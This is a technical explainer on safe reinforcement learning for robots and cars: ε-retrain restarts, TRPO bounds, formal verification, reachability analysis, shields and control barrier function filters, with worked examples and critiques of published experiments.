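Here $n$ is the number of steps so far and $N$ is the total. Right after the first collision, almost every episode starts in a retrain area. Halfway through training two thirds of them do, and the average over all of training is about 69%. Marzari's team say the decline is meant to avoid getting stuck with a poor choice of starts, and their proof describes $\varepsilon$ as shrinking to zero. But they tried minimum values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for $\varepsilon$ and chose 0.5, so their agents never returned to using only ordinary starts.

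Each stored area is equally likely to be chosen for a restart, so a spot where the robot crashed once gets as much practice as one where it crashed fifty times. The store holds at most 500 areas. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each area gets one episode in 20 when the store holds ten areas, but one in 1,000 when it is full. The published algorithm has no step for removing areas that the agent has mastered, so the areas where it still crashes get less practice as the store fills.

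### A box with seven features

In the paper's navigation example, the state has seven features, presumably laser distances scaled so that 1 means a clear view. With $\omega = 0.05$, the box around the state before the collision keeps the three features facing the obstacle close to 0 and the other four close to 1.

Suppose the robot later collides in almost the same place, and $\beta = 0.03$. The distance between two intervals is the gap between their lower ends or the gap between their upper ends, whichever is larger. The second column below is the published box, and the third is an invented second collision.

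| Feature | Stored area | New box | Distance | Merged area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 0.95–1 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.02 | 0.93–1 |
| $x_1$ | 0.03–0.08 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03–0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0–0.05 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.01 | 0–0.06 |
| $x_3$ | 0.03–0.08 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02–0.08 |
| $x_4$, $x_5$, $x_6$ | 0.95–1 | 0.95–1 | 0 | 0.95–1 |

Every distance is at most 0.03, so the algorithm merges the two areas. Each merged interval runs from the smaller lower end to the larger upper end. If the new interval for $x_1$ had been 0.07–0.12, its distance would have been 0.04, and the algorithm would have kept two separate areas even though the other six features match.

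Merging cannot make an interval wider than $\omega + \beta$, which is 0.08 in this example. A new box always has width $\omega$, and it can stretch a stored interval on one side only if the ends on the other side are within $\beta$ of each other.

The real navigation task has 22 features, some of which describe where the goal is relative to the robot. Two collisions with the same doorpost will therefore usually end up in separate areas if the robot was heading for a goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. This means a troublesome doorway can fill many slots in the store. That may be useful, since the agent then practises more at a doorway that causes many different collisions, but it also means that locations are not represented equally in the store.

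The box also describes what the robot observes, but restarting the robot in a simulator requires a position. Many combinations of readings inside the box may not match any position in the room. The designer therefore has to find a position whose readings fall inside the box, or keep the simulator's record of where the robot was.

### The bound on improvement

The learning algorithm TRPO comes with a guarantee that Marzari and colleagues extend to their restarts. If $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, their returns are related by

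$$\psi(\pi') = \psi(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The new policy gains the advantages of the actions it takes. The difficulty is that the sum runs over the states the new policy would visit, which nobody knows before running it. TRPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead, which gives an estimate $L_\pi(\pi')$. The error of this estimate is limited:

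$$|\psi(\pi') - L_\pi(\pi')| \ \le\ \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest probability, in any state, that the two policies choose different actions, and $k$ is the largest absolute advantage. If the estimated gain exceeds this error, the new policy is certainly better than the old one.

In practice the guarantee covers only tiny changes. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 1$ and a new policy acts differently 1% of the time, the error can be almost 4 points. The estimated gain can be at most 2 points, because each step contributes at most $2\alpha k = 0.02$ and the discount factors add up to 100. With this $\gamma$, an update can carry a guarantee only if it changes fewer than about 0.5% of the agent's choices. Marzari's team acknowledge that most practical deep-learning algorithms do not follow the procedure the guarantee justifies.

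For a mixture of ordinary starts and retrain starts, they prove that

$$|\bar\psi(\pi') - \bar L_\pi(\pi')| \ \le\ \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,k + \varepsilon\,k'\big]$$

The bars indicate the mixture, and $k'$ is the largest advantage possible after the agent starts in a retrain area. If $k'$ is half of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the possible error falls by a quarter. If $k' = k$, the bound is the same as TRPO's, so the restarts cannot make the bound worse if $k' \le k$.

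The appendix's derivation of $k' \le k$ is circular because it starts from the inequality that $k' \le k$ should support. The appendix also argues, more soundly, that retrain areas are part of the state space, so an agent with ordinary starts can reach every state that an agent starting in a retrain area can. This holds if ordinary starts cover every state. However, the bound probably isn't tighter in the cases that matter. The choice of action usually matters most just before a collision, so the largest advantage anywhere is likely to be in or near a retrain area, which would make $k'$ equal to $k$.

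### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to the return under mixed starts, but a deployed robot will not start next to a wall half the time. Suppose an update raises the return from retrain starts by 10 points and lowers the return from ordinary starts by 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the mixed return rises by 2.5 points, so the update counts as an improvement even though the robot performs worse from ordinary starts.

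Collisions affect the bound only through the penalty in the reward, so a policy that collides more often still counts as an improvement if it earns enough reward elsewhere.

The formula for the mixed return also uses the same starting value, $\psi(\pi)$, for ordinary starts and starts in retrain areas. If the old policy earns 50 points from ordinary starts and 10 from retrain areas, its mixed return at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 30, but the formula gives 50. This mistake doesn't affect the bound, because $\psi(\pi)$ appears in both $\bar\psi$ and $\bar L$ and cancels in their difference.

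More seriously, the mixture of starts changes throughout training as $\varepsilon$ falls and new collisions add new areas. Each update may improve the return under the current mixture, but improvements under different mixtures do not add up to steady progress under any one of them.

There is also a probable misprint in the constants. To turn the bound into a rule for updates, Marzari and colleagues replace $\alpha^2$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. This should leave $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, as in the preceding step, but their final result has $1-\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two differ by a factor of 199, so anyone who used the printed constant would allow for far too little error.

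So the theory shows that mixing the starts does not break TRPO's guarantee. Whether it reduces collisions is a question for experiments.

### Four tasks and 1,600 training runs

Marzari and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two, a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a running robot (HalfCheetah) have to move forward without exceeding speed limits of 0.74 and 3.21 metres per second respectively. In the third, the agent schedules generators on a small power grid without breaking the grid's operating limits. In the fourth, a wheeled robot drives to random goals without a map and has to avoid collisions.

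They added ε-retrain to four learning algorithms: TRPO, the related PPO, which needs less computation, and the Lagrangian versions of both. TRPO and PPO agents received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation, while the Lagrangian versions also had a limit on the number of violations. They ran each method 50 times on each task, for a total of 1,600 training runs, far more than is usual in this field.

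With fixed penalties, the method reduced violations on both speed-limit tasks and on the power grid. The two running robots also earned less reward, as expected, because their reward is proportional to speed and the plain versions earned more by breaking the limit. In navigation, PPO with ε-retrain collided less and earned more than plain PPO. TRPO ended with about the same number of collisions either way, but ε-retrain helped it learn to avoid them sooner and reach a higher return.

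The results for the Lagrangian versions are more mixed. The table shows the share of training steps at which the agents were breaking their limit.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

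ε-retrain almost eliminated violations for the running robots under PPO-Lagrangian, barely changed them in navigation (the only task about collisions), and increased them on the power grid.

These figures are somewhat unfair to ε-retrain, because most of its training episodes began close to a past violation. An agent that breaks its limit as often as another despite harder starts is probably the better one. Marzari and colleagues attribute the rise in violations on the power grid to restarting the agent while the grid is unstable. They report that the ε-retrain agent eventually managed the grid well, while the plain Lagrangian agents failed to solve the problem efficiently.

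By the end of training, all the Lagrangian agents met their limits. The navigation limit was loose, however, allowing 20 steps of contact in a 500-step episode. The robots trained with ε-retrain ended with about as many collisions as the others but navigated better.

On the speed-limit tasks, the plain Lagrangian versions finished with higher returns. Marzari's team suggest that these agents broke the limit more often during training and so explored more. Alternatively, early restarts near past violations may have pushed up the multiplier and made the agents with ε-retrain too cautious. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

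They also lack a useful comparison with agents that restart equally often from other states they have visited. An agent that restarts from past violations differs from an ordinary agent both in starting mid-episode and in starting from failures, so a designer would need this comparison to find out whether the failures matter.

### Proving what a network does inside a box

A designer normally estimates a collision rate by running test episodes, which can miss rare failures. Marzari and colleagues also used formal verification, which proves statements about a network's output for every input in a region.

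The basic technique pushes intervals through the network. Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed from the free distance ahead, $x$, scaled between 0 and 1:

$$\text{speed} = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$$

The speed rises with the distance up to 0.5 and then stays there. Suppose the designer wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.8. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. This doesn't prove the claim, because 1 is above 0.8. The range is too wide because it combines the first term's largest value with the second term's smallest, although no single distance produces both.

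The verification tool therefore splits the region and checks each half. For distances up to 0.5, the speed is at most 0.5, so this half is safe. For distances from 0.5 to 1, the upper limit is still 1. Splitting this half again gives an upper limit of 0.75 in each part, which completes the proof for every distance, including those that testing would miss.

If the network breaks the requirement in some parts of the region, the tool can add up their sizes and report what share of the region is unsafe. Marzari's team did this for three retrain areas collected during training. For each area, they determined the lowest forward and turning speeds that would cause a collision, and the tool measured the share of the area where the policy reached those speeds.

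| Method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014% | 0.67% | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.006% | 0% | 0.012% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.0004% | 0.007% | 0.46% |

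The unsafe share was smaller with ε-retrain in ten of the twelve comparisons. It was larger for TRPO in area 3 and for TRPO-Lagrangian in area 1, where it rose eightfold, but only to one part in 250,000. The benefit was clear for both versions of PPO and small or inconsistent for both versions of TRPO.

Marzari and colleagues describe these percentages as probabilities of colliding in each area. This is accurate only if all readings inside the box are equally likely, and some of them may never occur. The three areas also came from the training of ε-retrain agents, which gave those agents an advantage in the test. The results are good evidence that the agents learned something from their practice, but they don't measure how often the agents collide elsewhere in the building.

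### The test on a real robot

Marzari's team then transferred policies from simulation to a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled research robot. They compared TRPO with and without ε-retrain in several difficult situations, sometimes with part of the laser scan blocked. For each method, they used the trained agent that verification had rated safer. They report that, as they expected, the agent trained without ε-retrain drove straight at its goal and collided, while the ε-retrain agent took a longer, safer route.

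The team gives no number of trials or collisions, so the test is more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement. The contrast is also larger than the earlier results suggest, because in simulation the two versions of TRPO ended with about the same number of collisions, and verification found little difference between them. The difficult situations may have revealed a real difference that averages hide, but the team chose those situations itself.

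### What the method needs

ε-retrain requires a simulator that can reset to a chosen state, which rules out most training on physical robots. Marzari and colleagues consider this reasonable, since most reinforcement learning takes place in simulation.

The cost signal also has to register the right event. If it registers only contact, an arm like Hao's can pass a centimetre from a pillar without creating a retrain area there.

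The method also requires states near a collision to be risky. This is plausible for a robot near a wall, since it can usually still hit the wall after being moved 2 cm. On a power grid, however, a small change in one quantity can be the difference between an overload and normal operation. Marzari's team therefore set $\omega$ to zero for the grid, so that the agent restarts from the exact state before the violation. But their merge rule would still combine two such states within $\beta$ of each other into a box, and the states between them may be harmless.

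In 2026 the method's developers extended the theory to value-based algorithms, which learn the action values $Q(s,a)$ and choose the action with the highest one. They found that ε-retrain preserves the convergence properties of these algorithms without additional assumptions. This holds in a small problem, where the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action, because classical Q-learning finds the right values under any pattern of starts as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. Retrain starts add visits to some states, and ordinary starts still cover the rest as long as $\varepsilon$ stays below 1. With a neural network, there is usually no convergence guarantee to preserve.

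### Do the failures matter?

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) includes the comparison that the ε-retrain experiments lack. Chen and Xie trained agents on a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions and most losses come late. In an early measurement, the last boss fight accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions and 59% of its losses.

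Restart points fell into twelve situations, such as the start of an act or of a boss fight. Some agents always started from the beginning. Others started half of their episodes from states they had visited before, spread evenly over the twelve situations. A third group did the same but chose situations according to where the agent had recently lost. Each version trained from three initial networks with each of two characters, Regent and Silent, for a total of 18 training runs.

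With Regent, the agents that practised their failures won 10.6% of test games, compared with 7.0% for both other groups. For every initial network, they also won more than the agents whose restarts were spread evenly. With Silent, all three groups won between 5.2% and 5.6%. For Regent, then, the gain came from choosing restarts by failure, since restarting mid-game did not help by itself. There were only three runs per version, and Chen and Xie claim only a consistent direction for Regent and no clear effect for Silent.

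They also tried concentrating practice on the final boss fight at the highest difficulty, with an added reward for each fight and four attempts at each. One character did not improve, and Regent's wins fell from 138 to 102 in 1,024 games. The extra reward may partly explain this, but the result suggests that practising one trouble spot too intensively can make an agent worse.

Chen and Xie explain why practising where the agent loses most often can be the wrong choice. Suppose a run has two stages, and the agent passes the first 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. It loses 40% of its runs at the first stage, loses 30% at the second and wins the other 30%. Raising the first success rate by 10 points increases wins to 35%, while raising the second by 10 points increases them to 36%, so the second stage is the better place to practise even though the agent loses fewer runs there.

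As with ε-retrain, the restarts change which situations the agent trains on. Chen and Xie do not correct for this and call each such update a heuristic step towards winning complete games. They then measure success only from ordinary starts, which is also the right test for a robot.

### How far back to go

ε-retrain goes back a single step, and this may be too late, because the state before a crash may already be irrecoverable. All actions then have nearly the same value, so their advantages are close to zero and the agent learns almost nothing from the restart. A slow robot whose actions set its speed directly can usually still turn away, which may be why one step was enough in navigation.

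Research on humanoid robots has moved the restart earlier. These robots learn to imitate recorded human movements, and an episode can start at any moment of a recording. *BeyondMimic* (2025) divides the recordings into one-second pieces and starts more often in pieces with a high failure rate. It also gives extra weight to the moments shortly before a failure, which are more likely to contain its cause. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) raises the chance of starting several steps before a fall, on the assumption that a misstep or collision at that point led to the fall.

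Sampling by failure rate is better than keeping a permanent store of failures in one respect, because the rates fall as the agent improves and practice then moves elsewhere. But it can also concentrate practice on movements that nobody could perform. To limit this, *X-WBC* (2026) samples starts from a four-second window before recent failures, caps the failure rate used for sampling at 50 times the average, and draws a tenth of its samples uniformly. It also drops any piece with a failure rate above 98%, since most of these contain faulty recordings or physically implausible movements.

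Dropping hopeless starts would be risky for a designer who wants to avoid collisions. A state that always ends in a crash may be truly hopeless, or the agent may not have found the way out yet. In the first case she should restart the agent earlier, and in the second she should let it keep trying. Chen and Xie use a softer rule. If the agent has started from a state $n$ times and lost $\ell$ times, they choose that state with a weight of

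$$w = 0.1 + 4q(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{\ell + 1}{n + 2}$$

A state where the agent lost four of eight attempts has a weight of 1.1, while one where it lost all eight has a weight of 0.46. The agent therefore practises most in states where the outcome is uncertain, but it keeps trying the others.

When a simulator cannot jump to a chosen state, they instead store the game's random seed and the sequence of actions, and replay them up to the point they want. This restores the exact situation, including what the agent can't observe, provided the simulator always responds in the same way. Over the six runs with failure-driven restarts, the replays added 135 million extra simulated decisions to the 301 million that the agents collected.

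### Continuing after the collision

A robot that has just collided is already in a difficult position, so the designer could let it carry on. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot this way. They gave it the usual penalty of 10 for each collision but reset the scene only after the second one.

Wang and colleagues treat every collision as the end of an episode when they calculate values, so that rewards collected afterwards do not offset the penalty. They also leave the robot's first collision-free step after a crash out of the training data, because in real use the trial would already be over.

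Each version had ten training runs of 50,000 steps. The share of trips completed without a collision or timeout rose from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on an unfamiliar one. These gains are modest, but the method needs no stored areas and no simulator that can restore a chosen state. Small collision budgets worked most consistently. With a larger budget, a robot stuck against a wall can fill its memory with nearly identical crashes. The method also gives the robot only one more chance at each obstacle, while ε-retrain can bring it back hundreds of times.

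After a crash, something has to move a physical robot back to where it can continue. For fast driving, *ReBound* (2026) uses a fixed recovery policy that returns the car to a usable position. The value of a collision then depends on how long the recovery takes. If the car can expect a return of 50 once it is driving again, and recovery takes 50 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, that return is worth about 30 at the moment of the crash. Treating the crash as the end of the episode would make it worth 0, and ignoring the recovery time would make it worth 50, which according to *ReBound* makes learning unstable.

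This is a sensible way to estimate the return for a car that has to learn on a real track. But it weakens the deterrent against collisions, because a car that can recover loses only 20 of the 50 points. A designer who cares about the damage as well as the delay has to add the other 30 points to the collision penalty.

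## Emergency braking and swerving with unsafe states computed in advance

With ε-retrain, the designer learns which situations are dangerous only after the agent crashes. When engineers understand a vehicle's motion well, the designer can calculate many of these situations in advance.

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs the following distance to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

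If a wall is 20 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s even under full braking. A contact penalty is still zero at that point because the car hasn't touched anything yet.

### The best outcome still possible

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, extends this calculation to other vehicles and manoeuvres. Let $g(s)$ be the car's distance from the obstacle, counted as negative inside it. The reachability value $V(s)$ is the smallest distance over the rest of the drive if the car does the best it can:

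$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

For a car that can only brake, this value is $d - v^2/2a$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ is its braking deceleration. If the car needs 25 m to stop, the value is +5 m when the wall is 30 m away and −5 m when it is 20 m away. States with a negative value are unsafe and together form the backward reachable tube. They include crashes and the states that Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable. All other states form the safe set.

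An ordinary value function adds up rewards, but this one keeps the worst moment. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big(g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The table follows the car under full braking.

| Time | Speed | Distance, wall at 30 m | Distance, wall at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 30 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | 14 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 4 m/s | 6 m | −4 m |
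| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | 5 m | −5 m |

Applying the formula from the last row upward gives every earlier state the final distance as its value. The state 4 m from the wall at 12 m/s therefore has a value of −5, although the car has not yet reached the wall.

Gusts of wind or slippery patches can make the outcome worse than planned, so the designer states how large such disturbances can be. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) defines the value as the smallest distance under the best control and the worst disturbance within that limit.

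A real car can also swerve. Moving 3 m sideways to avoid a parked car takes about 0.87 seconds if the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², and at 20 m/s the car travels about 17 m in that time. So when it is 20 m from the parked car, it can no longer brake in time but can still just swerve. This estimate treats the car as a point and ignores the time it takes to turn. It also leaves the car moving sideways at about 7 m/s as it passes the obstacle, so it may then spin or leave the road.

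### Learning the safe set from test drivers

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of swerve on a slippery road, where a friction coefficient of 0.3 limits braking to about 3 m/s². The car had to pass a stationary obstacle 40 m down a straight road and be back in its lane by 80 m. Car and obstacle were both rectangles 5 m long, which leaves roughly 35 m between them at the start, but stopping from 15 m/s, the speed of the paper's later test with a real car, would take about 38 m. The policy controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed.

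The safety margin combines the gap between the rectangles representing the car and the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. It is negative if the car touches the obstacle or becomes unstable. The state has six variables: the car's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the obstacle's relative position (two numbers) and heading.

They estimated the reachability value from recordings of real driving. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production passenger car. The researchers mirrored and shifted the recordings to get about 4.4 million samples, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories. A neural network then learned the value by moving its estimate for each recorded state and action towards a target. With positive values for safe states (Jiang and colleagues use the opposite sign), the target is

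$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big(g(s),\ V(s')\big)$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the recursion above. A $\gamma$ below 1 ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer, but it can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next 20 steps and then falls to −0.1 whatever the car does. The true value is −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting they used, the discounted value is

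$$1 - 1.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx +0.10$$

A margin that shrinks gradually gives a smaller error, but in the same direction.

Another approximation can make the estimate too cautious, because the network's state value leans towards the better actions in the recordings, which may be worse than the best possible ones. The update uses only the disturbances that occurred during the recorded drives, while the theory considers the worst one allowed. The learned value doesn't guarantee that a way to stay safe exists, whereas the exact reachability value does if the model is right.

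However, the unsafe region changes sensibly with the car's speed and heading. It gets longer in front of the obstacle as the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, and it becomes lopsided when the car points to one side.

Jiang and colleagues then turned the value into a cost for constrained training:

$$c(s) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ -V(s)/\epsilon_V)\big)$$

The cost is zero in the safe set and rises to 1 outside it, so the agent incurs it before any contact. Training limits the expected discounted total to 1, roughly one step at full cost or ten steps at a tenth of it. The reward still includes a separate collision penalty. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. It depends on accumulated violations and, to reduce overshoot, also on the size of the current violation and any rise in cost.

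### Every version missed the obstacle

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two variants, using ten random seeds for each. One variant replaced the reachability value with the current margin, so its cost stayed at zero until the car had hit something or lost stability. The other kept the reachability value but used an ordinary multiplier.

| Cost based on | Multiplier | No collision | Reached target | Lowest reachability value | Average steering angle |
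|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability value | Improved | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 5.3° |
| Current margin | Improved | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 5.9° |
| Reachability value | Ordinary | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 6.6° |

No version had any collisions, so the experiment gives no evidence that looking ahead prevents them. The versions differed after passing the obstacle, when the car trained on the current margin failed to reach the target in three of ten runs because it left the road or turned too far. Looking ahead should help with this, because a swerve that clears the obstacle can still make a skid unavoidable. But with so few runs, all three failures would fall on the same version about 21% of the time even if the first two versions were equally reliable.

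The lowest reachability value is a biased measure, because two of the three versions were trained to keep it positive. The comparison also omits a penalty based on the current margin that starts some distance before the limit, which would take less computation. Hao's proximity term had a large effect on a robot arm without any calculation of the arm's future motion.

The team then tested the policy in the real car on a slippery track, with electronic stability control switched off. They compared it with a conventional system that plans a path and follows it with a model predictive controller. Both systems reportedly avoided the obstacle, with clearances of about 1.15 m for the learned policy and 1.04 m for the conventional system. The learned policy drove much more smoothly. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s compared with 1.24 m/s, its peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second compared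 with 32.1, and its largest steering angle was less than half that of the conventional system.

This encouraging demonstration shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real car. It did not measure a crash rate, and the obstacle stood still in a known position. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles, other traffic and changing grip for future work.

### Checking every action

Jiang and colleagues use the safe set only during training, so the finished policy can still steer the car out of it. A safety filter checks each action before the vehicle carries it out.

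*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version of this method for reinforcement learning, called a shield. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds", and supplies a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the rule and the model as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every state from which the agent can always prevent a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. In both cases it interferes only when an action would endanger safety. It would slow a car heading towards a cliff long before the edge, while the car can still stop.

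A filter built on reachability works the same way without dividing the world into a finite set of states. Suppose the car's controller acts ten times a second. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, and it needs 25 m to stop. The filter therefore lets it hold its speed until less than 27 m remains, then brakes at full force. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021) calls this least restrictive control. It gives the agent as much freedom as possible, but the sudden braking would make the ride unpleasant.

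### Slowing down gradually with a barrier function

A control barrier function makes the car slow down earlier and more gently. It is a safety margin $h(s)$, positive in safe states, together with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the condition for each step as

$$h(s_{\text{next}}) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_{\text{now}}), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

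If the margin is 0.5 and $\eta = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The following two must be at least 0.32 and 0.256, so the margin can approach zero but never fall below it. With $\eta = 1$, the next margin only has to be non-negative, which is the same as the least restrictive rule.

When a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it. For the braking car 30 m from the wall, $h = d - v^2/2a = 5$ m. If the car holds its speed for a tenth of a second, $d$ falls to 28 m and $h$ to 3 m. With $\eta = 0.2$, $h$ must be at least 4 m after that step, which requires braking at about 4 m/s² or more, so the filter chooses about 4 m/s². The car is therefore already slowing down at 30 m, where the least restrictive filter would still let it drive at full speed.

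Whether the filter can prevent a crash depends on the choice of $h$. With the plain distance, $h = d$, the filter would let the car hold 20 m/s until the wall was 10 m away. By then it would be far too late to avoid the crash by braking. At 9 m, the condition requires the next distance to be at least 7.2 m, but full braking leaves only 7.04 m, so no available action satisfies it. With $h = d - v^2/2a$, full braking keeps $h$ constant, so some action always satisfies the condition as long as $h$ is not negative.

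A barrier function therefore guarantees safety only if the car starts in a safe state, the model is right, and some available action always satisfies the condition. Designers often find barrier functions by hand, and these functions can exclude many safe states. According to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), the exact reachability value gives the largest set of states in which any controller can keep the system.

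### Learning behind a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't have to make the agent learn worse or limit how well it can do, although engineers often assume that filters do. Such a filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the best policy behind it gets exactly as much reward as the best policy that never fails. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges behind the filter, and every training episode stays safe.

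The theorem assumes that the filter uses the largest possible safe set and that every episode starts inside it. A filter with a smaller set removes some safe actions that the best policy may need. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled car to reach a goal among pillars, and to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of the reachability value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. Over five runs per task, the filter that simulated the stop had no violations during training. The filter using the network's estimate had some, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

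Zero violations is the result the theory predicts for a valid filter. It depends on predicting the car's motion exactly, which is possible when the same simulator both makes the predictions and runs the car. The number of violations with the learned estimate is only a measurement and could differ for another task or network.

### Barrier values as a reward

A designer can also use the barrier condition to score actions during training and leave the finished policy unfiltered. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did this for simulated vehicles that share their positions and speeds with each other at a four-way junction. They considered filtering hard to scale because many safety conditions apply at once and depend on what several vehicles do. For example, ten vehicles form 45 pairs, each with its own condition.

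Their score measures by how much an action satisfies or breaks the condition. In the simple form above, it is

$$\psi = h(s_{\text{next}}) - (1-\eta)\,h(s_{\text{now}})$$

Xu and Alrifaee approximate the change in $h$ from the vehicles' equations of motion. An action with $\psi \ge 0$ has no penalty. When $\psi$ is negative, the penalty grows in proportion to the violation until it reaches 1 at a threshold the designer chooses. For the car 30 m from the wall, holding its speed gives $\psi = 3 - 4 = -1$ and braking at 4 m/s² gives 0. A proximity penalty like Hao's would be almost the same for both actions, because they leave the car in nearly the same position after a tenth of a second.

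They compared this reward with one that penalises small distances and one that penalises a short time to collision, training policies with a range of settings for each. The test score over 60 seconds adds 1 for every vehicle that leaves the junction, and subtracts 1 for every collision and a small amount for uncomfortable driving. They also calculated how much a barrier filter would have corrected each policy's actions, but did not apply the corrections.

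| Safety term in the reward | Average score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Filter correction at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier value | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward's main advantage is that it needs little tuning. It has one safety setting where the others have two, and its score stayed positive at every value tested. With good settings, the time-to-collision reward came fairly close. The averages depend on which settings the researchers chose to test, so the best scores are a fairer comparison of what a designer could achieve with thorough tuning.

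The score doesn't show how safe the vehicles were, because 9 exits without a collision and 18 exits with 9 collisions both give 9 points before the deduction for comfort. The study also didn't test a policy with the filter switched on, so we can't tell from it whether training on the barrier value is safer than filtering. The vehicles were also small simulated models with a top speed of 1 m/s.

The barrier reward penalises dangerous actions but does not prevent them. Each vehicle's penalty is an average over all the other vehicles, and this average makes up a third of the safety term. With ten vehicles, the largest penalty for endangering one other vehicle is therefore $1/27$, or about 0.04 per step, while driving at full speed along the route adds up to 0.1 to the reward. A filter would block the dangerous action regardless of its reward.

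### Wrong models and hidden obstacles

At 20 m/s, a filter that assumes 8 m/s² of braking starts to brake 25 m from the wall. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m and crashes, even though the filter worked as designed. The safety guarantee applies to the model, and only tests on real roads can show whether the model is accurate enough.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the designer needs only a rough, cautious model, not a complete one. She can calculate the filter for the worst grip she expects. If that grip limits braking to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s has to keep 67 m clear, even on dry days when 25 m would be enough.

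The filter also requires the obstacle's position, so it can't be used for Hao's arm, where the pillars are hidden. For a car, the designer could treat every hidden area as occupied, but the car would then have to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, which might mean walking pace near a row of parked vans.

### Too many variables to calculate exactly

The standard way to calculate the reachability value is to divide the state space into a grid and compute the value at every point. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, says that this exponential growth makes direct calculation intractable in most cases. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six.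 Jiang and colleagues use a car with six state variables and one stationary obstacle. A second, moving obstacle would add at least four more variables for its position and velocity.

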